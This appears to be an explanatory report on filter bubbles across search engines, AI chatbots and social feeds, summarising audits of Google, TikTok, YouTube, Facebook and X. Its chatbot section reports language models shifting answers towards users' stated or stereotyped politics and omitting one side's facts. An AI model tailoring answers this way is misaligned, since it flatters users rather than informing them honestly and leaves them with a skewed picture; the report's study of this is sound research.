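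The slant scores apply to whole websites. If a Republican and a Democrat both got *New York Times* links, one to a report on crime and the other to a report on police misconduct, the study would record no difference between them. The scores could therefore miss some of the separation both in what people saw and in what they opened, so this doesn't obviously explain why the gap was larger in what they opened.

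Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at the Sapienza University of Rome, raised broader doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023). He called the study well designed but pointed out that it covered only one platform, during two periods of intense political interest. He also argued that confirmation bias and algorithmic selection together produce echo chambers. If so, the effect of users' choices is hard to separate from the effect of the algorithm, because their earlier clicks may have shaped their later results.

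The design partly answers that last objection. The extension recorded what Google showed people in their everyday browsers, with their accumulated history. If years of partisan clicking had strongly tilted their results, the gap in exposure would already include the effect, and that gap was small. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the team had "just never found this effect of Google strongly personalizing" results by partisanship, in work going back to 2013. His colleague David Lazer went further and said Google does not prioritise the news sites a person frequents. That is too strong, because Matter and Hodler's browsers did get more of the sites they had visited before the 2020 election, though without a partisan tilt.

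Search engines can also influence what people type. Ekström and colleagues note that search engines suggest wordings, and that earlier results may change how people phrase later searches. The statistical adjustment treats the query as purely the user's choice, so it could attribute too much of the difference in results to the user.

The exposure gap is an average across every kind of search that returned news, and few of those searches can have been about anything as divisive as abortion. Robertson and colleagues could therefore be right that partisans see much the same news on Google overall, while Habib and colleagues are right that they see different pages on the subjects they disagree about most.

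### Narrow queries and broader results

If wording matters, a search engine could compensate by answering a broader question than the one the user typed. Leung and Urminsky tested this idea in the later parts of a project of 21 studies and 9,906 participants.

The researchers first checked that one-sided queries can affect beliefs. In six experiments, they randomly assigned 1,658 people to type one of two opposite queries into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their queries, by between 0.29 standard deviations (for crime rates) and 1.39 (for nuclear energy). In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results regardless of which query they believed had produced them, and the difference vanished, so it had come from the search results rather than the wording of the task.

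These experiments show the effect of one-sided queries, which most people don't type. A further study of 751 people gives a better idea of the effect in ordinary use. Half searched for the health effects of caffeine in their own words, and half typed "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own words, each extra point of prior belief went with an extra 0.64 points of belief after the search, compared with 0.55 among the others. The broad query therefore slightly weakened the link between prior and later beliefs. In the group that used its own words, the influence of prior beliefs on wording, and of wording on later beliefs, accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7%, so people mostly kept their beliefs for reasons other than how they worded their searches.

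Users did not correct the problem well on their own. In a study of 130 people, running a second search made no detectable difference. Asking people beforehand to consider how the opposite query might have changed their view roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks.

Leung and Urminsky then built their own search engine, which looked up results on Google. For half of 193 participants, it secretly alternated the results for their own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". These people viewed caffeine more favourably afterwards, averaging 4.72 compared with 4.22 for those who saw only results for their own query. They rated their results just as useful and relevant as the others did. A study of ageing and thinking ability, with 770 people, had a similar outcome.

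The broader results changed the average opinion, but this doesn't show that people who disagreed at the start moved closer together, or that the new opinion was more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also expect a smaller effect where people hold strong political views. They warn that broader results can expose some users to misinformation they would otherwise have avoided, which is a serious drawback when one side of a question is false.

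### Two questions about vaccines

Suppose two parents with babies of the same age live in the same street and use identical phones. One has heard a worrying story and types "are vaccines harmful", while the other needs to book an appointment and types "vaccine schedule". The engine gives no weight to their profiles (*w* = 0 in the earlier scoring formula), so only relevance counts. These invented scores show how well six pages answer each query.

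| Page | "are vaccines harmful" | "vaccine schedule" |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency: vaccine safety | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Encyclopaedia: side effects of vaccines | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper: parents who blame a vaccine | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Health agency: which vaccine at what age | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Clinic: catching up on missed doses | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| School: proof of vaccination | 0.15 | 0.84 |

If the engine shows three results, the first parent gets the top three pages in the table and the second gets the bottom three, so they have no link in common. Yet if they swapped phones and repeated their own searches, each would get the same results as before. An auditor who sent either query from both phones would find identical results and correctly report no personalisation.

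The first parent's page isn't necessarily a bubble. Its top result explains what is known about vaccine safety, and reading it may reassure a worried person and leave them better informed than the neighbour, who never asked. Both parents' first results also come from the same health agency, so a study that compared websites rather than individual pages would count those results as shared.

What they read next depends on what they click. If the first parent opens the newspaper story and then searches for the vaccine it names, the next page will be about that vaccine's alleged harms, because that is what the parent is now asking about. The second parent books the appointment and stops searching. After a month, the first parent might have read twenty pages about whether vaccines are dangerous, while the second has read none.

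Other people's clicks can widen the gap. If most people who type "are vaccines harmful" are already worried and choose the newspaper story, an engine that ranks by pooled clicks may move it to the top for that query. A nursing student who typed the same words for an essay would then get the story first too, even on a new phone with no history.

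## Do AI search tools and chatbots answer the same question differently for different people?

AI search tools and chatbots can answer the same question differently for different people. When researchers tell a language model about a user's politics, its answers usually shift towards that user's side, though some models shift much more than others. There is far less evidence about ordinary users, whose chatbots can draw on past conversations but aren't given a political label. In one large experiment with newspaper readers, AI answers gave people more in common.

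### How a written answer can vary

A search engine that personalises its links can only select and reorder existing pages. A chatbot writes new text each time, so it can also vary the points it makes, their order and their wording. Two people could get answers that cite the same five articles in the same order, but one answer could emphasise a policy's drawbacks and the other its benefits. The Jaccard index and RBO, which compare only the links, would score those answers as identical.

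*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes how an AI search tool works. A language model rewrites the user's question as several web searches, the tool collects the top pages for each, and the model summarises those pages and writes an answer with citations. The usual way to personalise the answer is to give the model information about the user along with the question. If the model sees a note such as "the user is a landlord" when it writes its searches, the note can change what the tool finds. If the model sees the note only when it writes the answer, the note can still change how the model presents the findings.

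A chatbot can get information about a user from several places. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) describes two of ChatGPT's features. Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every conversation. Memory combines facts that ChatGPT has saved about the user with insights from past chats. It is on by default, and OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects those insights. Language models can also infer traits that a user never states, such as age or income, from hobbies, location and choice of words. A company that runs other services can also let its AI read the user's email or files.

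### Google's Personal Intelligence and Preferred Sources

In January 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation, so that it could tailor answers to individual users. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, people in the United States who paid for its AI Pro or AI Ultra plans could choose to connect Gmail and Google Photos. If one of them asked about coats for a trip, AI Mode could use a flight confirmation in their email showing a March trip to Chicago to suggest a windproof coat from a brand they liked. Google warned that the system might connect unrelated topics or get the context wrong.

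On 23 November 2026 Google announced that users could also connect Google Wallet, Google Drive and its chatbot, the Gemini app, to AI Mode (Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*). Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, reported that Wallet came first, with the other two due within weeks. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest account, in *Google's AI Mode Can Now Tap Your Wallet and Drive*. Personal Intelligence now also works in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with ordinary search results, and an icon below a tailored answer will let users see what context AI Mode used. The feature is still optional, works only with personal accounts and is not available in the UK or the rest of Europe, so it can't explain why two people in Manchester get different answers.

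Google is encouraging people to opt in. *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2026) reported pop-ups in AI Mode that invited users to "supercharge" their searches. Google also has a commercial interest in these connections. According to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the company changed its privacy policy in October so that insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts could shape the ads in AI Mode.

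Google's examples concern shopping, travel and personal finance, where a tailored answer is not political. But an inbox may also contain party newsletters and donation receipts. The studies described below did not test whether AI Mode uses such information when someone asks about politics.

With Preferred Sources, another Google feature, users name the news sites they want to see more often, so Google doesn't need to infer this. The feature was still available in November 2026, when the technology site Android Authority invited readers of Schenck's article to add the site as a preferred source. In the scoring formula used earlier, these users set their own affinity for an outlet. They can use the feature for selective exposure by picking only newspapers from one side, or broaden what they see by adding a newspaper from the other side.

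### Does ChatGPT tailor answers to opinions it remembers?

Studies of chatbots need a noise baseline even more than studies of search engines do, because the same person can ask a chatbot the same question twice and get two different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random.

Suppose a chatbot mentions climate change in 70% of its answers about the world's biggest problems. If two people with identical settings ask once each, there is a 42% chance that only one answer will mention it (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If one person's stored opinions reduce their figure to 40%, that chance rises only to 54%. A researcher who compares one answer from each person can't tell these two situations apart, and would have to ask the question many times from both accounts.

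Karadal and Keküllüoğlu opened three new ChatGPT accounts and invented two users, one with views typical of Republican voters and the other with views typical of Democrats. They gave ChatGPT each user's opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, through either custom instructions or memory, without naming a party. They then put eight other questions to GPT-4o in fresh chats, and asked the same questions without any information about the user. They mostly asked each question only once in each setup.

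ChatGPT did not save the opinions when the researchers repeated them up to ten times, so they discussed each subject with it until it saved something. It kept offering counterarguments to the Republican's views on vaccination and diversity programmes, and saved those views only when the researchers told it to remember them.

ChatGPT tailored its answers most clearly when users' opinions were in custom instructions. Asked for three ways to improve America, it told the Republican user to secure the border and reform immigration. Asked how to improve the world, it again recommended enforcing immigration laws, along with church programmes. It recommended investment in clean energy and universal education to the Democratic user. None of the four opinions mentioned immigration, so the model had apparently inferred a broader political outlook from them. The same theme is unlikely to have appeared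 in two separate answers by chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu report no border recommendations for the Republican user whose opinions were in memory.

Answers to other questions showed little tailoring. Answers about climate change were similar for everyone, and the choice of news stories was not clearly related to the user's politics. When the researchers repeated the news question on another day, the same account got mostly different stories.

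The researchers also used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap in distinct words between two answers. Answers for the Republican and Democratic users with memory had an average score of 0.24. For the Republican user alone, answers with memory and answers with custom instructions scored 0.23 when compared with each other. Vocabulary therefore differed no more between users with opposite politics than between the two methods for the same user. Without repeated answers under identical conditions, we can't tell whether these differences came from tailoring or chance.

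### Is it who people are or what they say?

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, dealt with randomness better. They set 13 models to the lowest available "temperature", which controls how much chance affects word choice, and averaged the results over 450 policy dilemmas. Each model commented on a short, balanced news item about a subject such as air-quality rules. The item came alone or with a description of the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a first-person opinion with no clue to who held it, or both.

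Three AI models, two of them among the 13 being tested, then scored each response from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). The researchers measured how far each cue moved the score. The table shows the difference between each model's shift for right-leaning cues and its shift for left-leaning ones.

| Model | Effect of stated identity | Effect of stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
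| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models shifted their answers towards the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Models that responded strongly to identity tended to respond weakly to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi's answers moved against the opinions users expressed. When a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, its answers moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with the stereotype.

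An opinion typed alongside a question is part of the query, and it has a similar effect to the one-sided search terms discussed earlier. A description of the user supplied by the system is closer to personalisation, because it could change the answer to a neutral question. A company that tested Kimi only with opinionated questions could conclude that the chatbot resists political pressure.

Tailoring to identity may also be harder to notice. The AI judges found that 9% of responses omitted one side's facts when the model had no information about the user. This rose to 28% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 20% when the model was given the user's group.

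The scores may not be precise, since the AI judges agreed only moderately with human raters on a sample of 100 responses (a correlation of 0.63). The instructions also made tailoring more likely. The researchers' example prompt describes the user's background, then tells the model to give an opinion without mentioning that background. Fu and colleagues suggest that their results may understate the effect in real use, because a long conversation gives a model more chances to accommodate the user. That is possible, but few real users begin by giving a chatbot a paragraph about their political group.

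### Can training make a model tailor its answers?

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained models on examples that named the user's party and showed which answers that party's supporters preferred. They then asked the models 160 new survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree, naming the user's party each time.

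Changing the party changed about 19–24% of Mistral-7B's answers, or 30 to 38 of the 160. Its answers to "Democrats" were, on average, 5 to 8 percentage points more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans than its answers to "Republicans" were. Only 3–4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers changed, with almost no shift in either direction. GPT-OSS-20B gave less consistent results.

These percentages measure how readily small models learned to tailor their answers, not how often commercial chatbots do so. The researchers call this test exploratory. They trained each model only once for it, so chance variation in training could explain some of the difference between Mistral and Qwen.

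### Whole models could drift towards their audiences

Törnberg and colleagues focused mainly on a second route, which needs no information about individual users. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, and each company trains its model on feedback from its own users, the models could diverge. People might then choose between them on political grounds even more than before, and the result would be closer to an echo chamber than to a filter bubble. An auditor who asked one chatbot the same question from two accounts would find no difference, because that chatbot would treat all its users the same way.

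An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence for the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. Over five runs, the two copies differed on an average of 41% of the 160 questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

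Some of this divergence may be chance, because the researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of feedback for comparison. In another of their tests, which used a smaller version of Qwen, the copies differed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 4% when both learned from the population as a whole. That 4% is probably close to the difference expected by chance, although it comes from a single run. The same test suggests that companies could guard against divergence by pooling feedback from different political groups before training on it.

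The effect also depended on how strongly the feedback changed the models. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral differed on only 3–4% of questions. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, the gap widened over time only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. No one has tested whether real people would notice the differences that training produced and switch chatbots because of them.

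### What is known about products in ordinary use?

Chatbots that search the web may be less able to tailor their answers, because they must work from the pages they find. Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5, all with web search turned on, about political parties in the United States and Japan. They used three user profiles that varied in political knowledge and ideology, and collected 3,861 answers. The profiles had little effect on what kinds of publisher the models cited, how much of the answer relied on each kind, or how faithfully the answers reflected their sources.

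However, the researchers were studying the risk of manipulation, so they sorted publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to place material with them. A left-leaning newspaper and a right-leaning one could fall into the same category, which means the result doesn't rule out a political difference in the choice of newspapers or in the text of the answers.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested a product that millions of people use, but their test accounts contained little except political opinions. A real account might hold years of recipes, computer code and homework, with a few political remarks among them. That history could weaken any political tailoring, or reveal much more about the person than four statements do. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

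### The Washington Post experiment

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment at the *Washington Post*. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, the newspaper randomly divided people who used its website's search box into two groups. One group of 26,639 people saw the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 people also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

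The researchers used software to sort articles into 58 topics, and defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. They counted each article a reader opened, and each AI answer the site displayed, as one unit divided among its topics. To measure how widely a person's reading was spread, they calculated the effective number of topics:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

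where *p* is each topic's share of the reading. Four topics with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one topic takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, the number falls to about 2.6.

| Average per reader | Links only | Links and AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Other information | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Effective number of topics | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

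With AI answers, readers consumed 69% more shared information and pairs of readers had more topics in common, but their attention also spread to less popular subjects. Both could happen because total consumption rose by 82%. Readers consumed more information on both shared and unshared topics, although shared topics made up slightly less of the total, 46% instead of 50%.

Most of the extra information came from the answers themselves. The share of people reached by at least one article or answer on a widely read topic rose from 37% to 55%, but it fell slightly, to 35%, when only opened articles were counted. The study counts every displayed answer as read, whether or not anyone read it. It also averages the topics of the articles an answer cites to get the answer's topics, so a single answer can easily cover more topics than a single article. The topics of the articles that individual readers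 opened did not become significantly more or less concentrated, but they did shift towards less popular ones.

The experiment is good evidence that adding AI answers to a search page doesn't necessarily separate people. It compared having an answer with not having one, rather than a tailored answer with a standard one, so it doesn't test personalisation. All the readers were also using one newspaper's archive, where two people looking up the same topic will probably find similar reporting. That may not be true of two people whose chatbots search the whole web.

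### Do chatbots give everyone a narrower range of knowledge?

If a chatbot gives everyone much the same answer, people will have more in common, but they may all miss the same things. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 language models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The researchers asked about each topic in 200 ways and used software to break the responses into 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing. They then applied the effective-number formula to claims instead of topics.

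Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 or so Google results for the same topic. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results, which made search 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's figure is 15.7% lower than Google's.

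This doesn't conflict with the *Washington Post*'s findings, because an AI answer can cover more topics while leaving out many of the claims about each one found in a full set of web pages. The comparison with search is also based on what is available rather than what people read. Few people open 40 results, and someone who would have read only the first might learn as much from a chatbot.

The narrowing varies with the model and the sources it is given. Newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen, and the study covers models released up to 2025, so the gap may have changed since. Models also produced more varied claims when given web pages to draw on. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

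How much this matters also depends on how many people rely on chatbots. About 10% use them for news each week, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*.

The models may also leave out more of what local-language sources say than of what English ones say. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about national events and public figures with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the eight countries they checked, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. Two people who ask in English about an event in one of those five countries may well get the same account, but it is likely to be closer to the English Wikipedia article than to the local one.

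## Do social feeds and video recommendations separate users more than search does?

Social feeds and video recommendations probably separate users more than search does. What people see seems to differ by their politics much more in feeds than on search results pages. Much of that difference comes from whom they follow and what they watch. How much the ranking adds depends on the platform and the year, and on X the ranking seems to show people more content that clashes with their values.

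No study has measured search and feeds on the same scale. The closest comparison is between two experiments that gave automated users one-sided histories. Matter and Hodler found that, before the 2020 US election, Google gave browsers with Democratic and Republican histories results with about the same political slant. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained accounts on strongly partisan videos. The first video on the YouTube homepage then came from the account's own side about four times in five.

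### What can researchers compare without a query?

Researchers audit a search engine by running the same query for different users. Social feeds don't require a query, so researchers have to hold something else constant when they audit them.

Researchers can audit video recommendations much as they audit search engines, by creating identical new sock puppet accounts, giving each a different viewing history, and comparing what the platform recommends.

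On YouTube, researchers can also start sock puppets from the same video. The site lists suggestions beside each video and plays the next one automatically, so a sock puppet can follow the recommendations for 20 videos while the researchers check whether the videos shift towards one side or towards extremes.

On Facebook or X, the natural baseline for measuring the effect of ranking is the posts from accounts a user follows. The user chose those accounts, so comparing their posts with the ranked feed shows what the ranking adds to that choice. This works less well on TikTok, whose main "For You" feed depends very little on whom people follow.

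Measuring a feed can also change it. TikTok videos play automatically, and the system may treat watching as a sign of interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) therefore describes a way to collect recommendations without triggering a "watch".

### Three patterns that are easy to confuse

Suppose 30% of the political posts available to a left-leaning user lean right, compared with 70% for a right-leaning user. The table shows how ranking could change the share of right-leaning posts each user sees.

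| What the ranking does | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Shows each user more of their own side | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Pushes everyone to the right | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Leads a few users to extreme content | 30% on average | 70% on average | 40 points |

Two users with opposing politics move apart, as Pariser feared, only if each sees more of their own side. An algorithm that pushes everyone to the right might matter in an election, but it leaves the two users as far apart as before. If one user in a thousand ends up with a feed full of extremist videos, the averages across users hardly change, although the consequences for that person could be serious.

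The patterns can also occur together. If the left-leaning user's figure fell to 25% and the right-leaning user's rose to 90%, the gap would widen and the average would move right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetric polarisation. The paper distinguishes it from symmetric polarisation, where both sides' feeds become more one-sided at the same rate, and from partisan bias, where every feed shifts towards one party. The fourth possibility is stasis, where accounts keep getting the mix they were trained on.

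### TikTok during and after the 2024 election

Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues set up 21 new TikTok accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, while neutral accounts skipped this step. Every account then spent six days watching the videos its For You feed recommended. The team attempted 567 runs, of which 323 produced usable data covering more than 280,000 recommendations.

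Both parties' accounts got feeds that leaned towards their own side, and the lean grew as the election approached. The accounts were new each week, so the growth must have come from a change in the videos available on TikTok or in how the system ranked them, not from a feedback loop drawing individual users deeper. Within each run, the amount of political content jumped after training and then declined, though it stayed well above the neutral accounts' level.

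Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Most of this opposing content attacked the account's own party. Democratic accounts got anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts got anti-Republican ones 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare in both groups.

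This is closest to asymmetric polarisation. The algorithm gave Democratic accounts more material hostile to their own party, though it did not make their feeds Republican. The Republican accounts were therefore in the tighter filter bubble, by the usual definition.

Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models that predicted recommendations from public metrics such as likes, plays and follower counts, and none produced a skew as large as the one they observed. They can't tell whether TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the rest. The channels used to train the accounts may also have contributed. The team matched the two parties' channels for popularity, but *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. If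 TikTok has more videos resembling a creator's than an officeholder's, it would be easier to find similar videos for the Republican accounts. The team also relied on transcripts to classify videos, and these were available for only about a quarter of the recommendations.

A later audit found a lean in the opposite direction. In January 2026, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* trained four accounts equally on right-leaning and left-leaning videos about US politics. On a scale where −1 means every political video opposed the right, their feeds started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. If the scale is a simple difference in shares, the share of political videos opposing the right rose from about 85% to about 90%.

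Four accounts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers suggest that US events at the time may explain the lean. Joe Biden was president during the 2024 audit and Donald Trump during this one. If TikTok always has a surplus of videos attacking whoever is in power, that could explain both results without the algorithm favouring either party, but neither study tested this.

The same researchers had trained another eight accounts on only one side of US politics in September 2025. These accounts kept getting mostly videos from that side and occasionally some from the other. Their feeds did not become more one-sided over 15 days, a pattern Ibrahim and colleagues call stasis.

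Each group of eight accounts watched and liked cooking videos when they appeared, as well as videos on its own topic. The accounts interested in politics saw 5,117 political videos between them, but those interested in vaccination saw only 126 videos on their topic, and those interested in climate change saw six. Cooking videos took over the vaccination and climate change feeds instead. Someone who wanted a feed full of arguments about vaccines might struggle to get one on TikTok, at least from these starting conditions.

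Politics made up roughly 60% to 80% of the feed for the accounts trained on it. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. The study used about 200 accounts around the 2024 election, and even those that engaged only with news and politics got an average of fewer than 0.3 news videos and 1.6 political videos per session.

The results may differ partly because the accounts showed different levels of interest in politics. The accounts in the later audit searched for political videos, watched them in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped almost everything else. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched whatever came up, and the political share of their feeds fell. TikTok may fill a feed with politics only if the user keeps seeking out political videos.

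*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) found that accounts that mostly followed lifestyle influencers still got campaign posts, but fewer than accounts that mostly followed news channels. Many TikTok users may therefore differ more in how much politics they see than in whether it comes from the left or the right.

### YouTube

The newest large YouTube audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), uses data from the 2022 French presidential campaign. It covers more than 12,000 sessions, each in a fresh browser with no history. The browser opened a random video from YouTube's French news section, then autoplay chose four more.

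Among recommended videos from identifiable politicians, the researchers counted 444,116 from the far left, 150,927 from the far right, and 1,415 from the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. This imbalance appeared at the first step and grew only slightly along the trail. It was not personalisation, because the browsers had no history, and anyone else without one could have got the same mix. The recommendations favoured both extremes at once, which would be hard to detect in a study that divides politics into left and right.

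The exact figures are doubtful. Figeac and colleagues classified politicians as a subset of creators native to YouTube, and that category received roughly 300,000 recommendations, yet the total they give for the far left and far right is about twice that. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the recommendations exaggerated the extremes or reflected what was on YouTube. Moderate politicians may have posted much less. Only five moderate-left channels and two centrist ones appeared among the thousand most recommended sources.

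Haroon and colleagues studied personalisation by training 100,000 sock puppet accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from its group. For very-left accounts, 77% of the first homepage recommendations were left-leaning and 16% were right-leaning. For very-right accounts, 82% were right-leaning and 8% were left-leaning. Across all eight videos visible without scrolling, the share that matched the account's side fell to 57% for very-left accounts and 69% for very-right accounts.

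The accounts then followed the suggested videos. After 20 steps, very-right accounts were getting 37% more very-right videos than at the start, while very-left accounts saw little change in the number from their own side. The videos' average slant barely became more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left, on a scale from −1 to 1.

At most 2.5% of recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Yet more than 32% of the accounts encountered at least one, and the share rose to 40% among very-right accounts. These figures are compatible because a small chance per recommendation adds up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2.5% chance of coming from a problematic channel, the chance of getting at least one is about 40%.

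Evidence on whether YouTube pushes all users in the same political direction is inconsistent. For Haroon and colleagues' centrist accounts, the first recommended video was right-leaning 44% of the time, more often than it was centrist or left-leaning. But *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), an experiment with 360 accounts, found that recommendations skewed left.

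### Does YouTube narrow or moderate what people watch?

*Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the findings of Haroon and colleagues. In the study, bots first replayed the viewing histories of real people. Some then continued with the videos the person had actually gone on to watch, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of such content. According to Figeac and colleagues, the study found that recommendations had a moderating effect and that people's own preferences explained most of the variation in partisan viewing.

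The two studies differ mainly in what they compare the recommendations with. Suppose a new user gets 40% right-leaning videos, while a committed conservative gets 70% but would choose 90% without recommendations. The conservative's recommendations are tailored and one-sided compared with the new user's, but moderate compared with the conservative's own choices.

In Haroon and colleagues' study, the very-left and very-right accounts had watched only videos from their own side, and YouTube filled their feeds mostly, but not entirely, with videos from that side. YouTube therefore sorts people by their politics, as the filter-bubble thesis predicts, but it may still show strong partisans a more varied mix of videos than they would choose for themselves.

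Comparing recommendations with people's own choices could understate the algorithm's effect, because years of earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices. Bots that replay a recent history can't remove that influence. Sock puppets, by contrast, probably get more one-sided recommendations than most users do, because few real people watch 100 videos in a row from one side.

YouTube's recommendations can also draw on what people do on other sites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent 100 automated browsers to news articles on other sites and checked their YouTube homepages afterwards. In Chrome, which allowed tracking, recommended videos became more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. There was no such increase in Brave, which blocks trackers. The effect is tiny, and a video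 debunking a false claim could also score as similar to it. The team has not yet measured the videos' political slant.

Video recommendations may also separate users by gender, not just by party. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026), profiles that behaved like men and profiles that behaved like women got about the same share of right-leaning content, 11.5% and 12.5%. But the male profiles got more polarised content overall, while the female profiles got more neutral content with less conflict.

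### Facebook and X

Pariser described his conservative friends vanishing from Facebook, but sock puppets can't measure how much ranking removes from what a person's own contacts post. In *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election to compare the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that did appear, and the news that people engaged with.

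On Facebook, liberal and conservative audiences were highly segregated in what they could have seen, more segregated in what the platform showed them, and more still in what they engaged with. The ranking therefore seems to have widened a division that people's friends, pages and groups had already created, and their own clicks widened it further. On Google, by contrast, Robertson and colleagues found only a small partisan gap in the news people saw.

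The division on Facebook was also lopsided. A substantial set of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and most of the news that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false circulated among this audience. This resembles an echo chamber more than an individual filter bubble, because its members shared the same sources. However, the difference between what was available to users and what they were shown doesn't measure the algorithm's effect alone, since what people see also depends on how often they log in and how far they scroll.

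X's algorithm seems to favour posts that conflict with users' values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they chose, with the algorithm's "For You" feed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

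The researchers say this happens because people often reply to posts that anger them, and X treats a reply as interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that the effect was stronger for people who identified as Democrats, though it is unclear why.

This is the reverse of Pariser's third claim, that personalisation favours what people already believe. But a post can offend someone's values without coming from the other party. The For You feed can also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and people presumably follow accounts they find agreeable, so some of the mismatch may come from the wider pool of accounts rather than from how X ranks posts.

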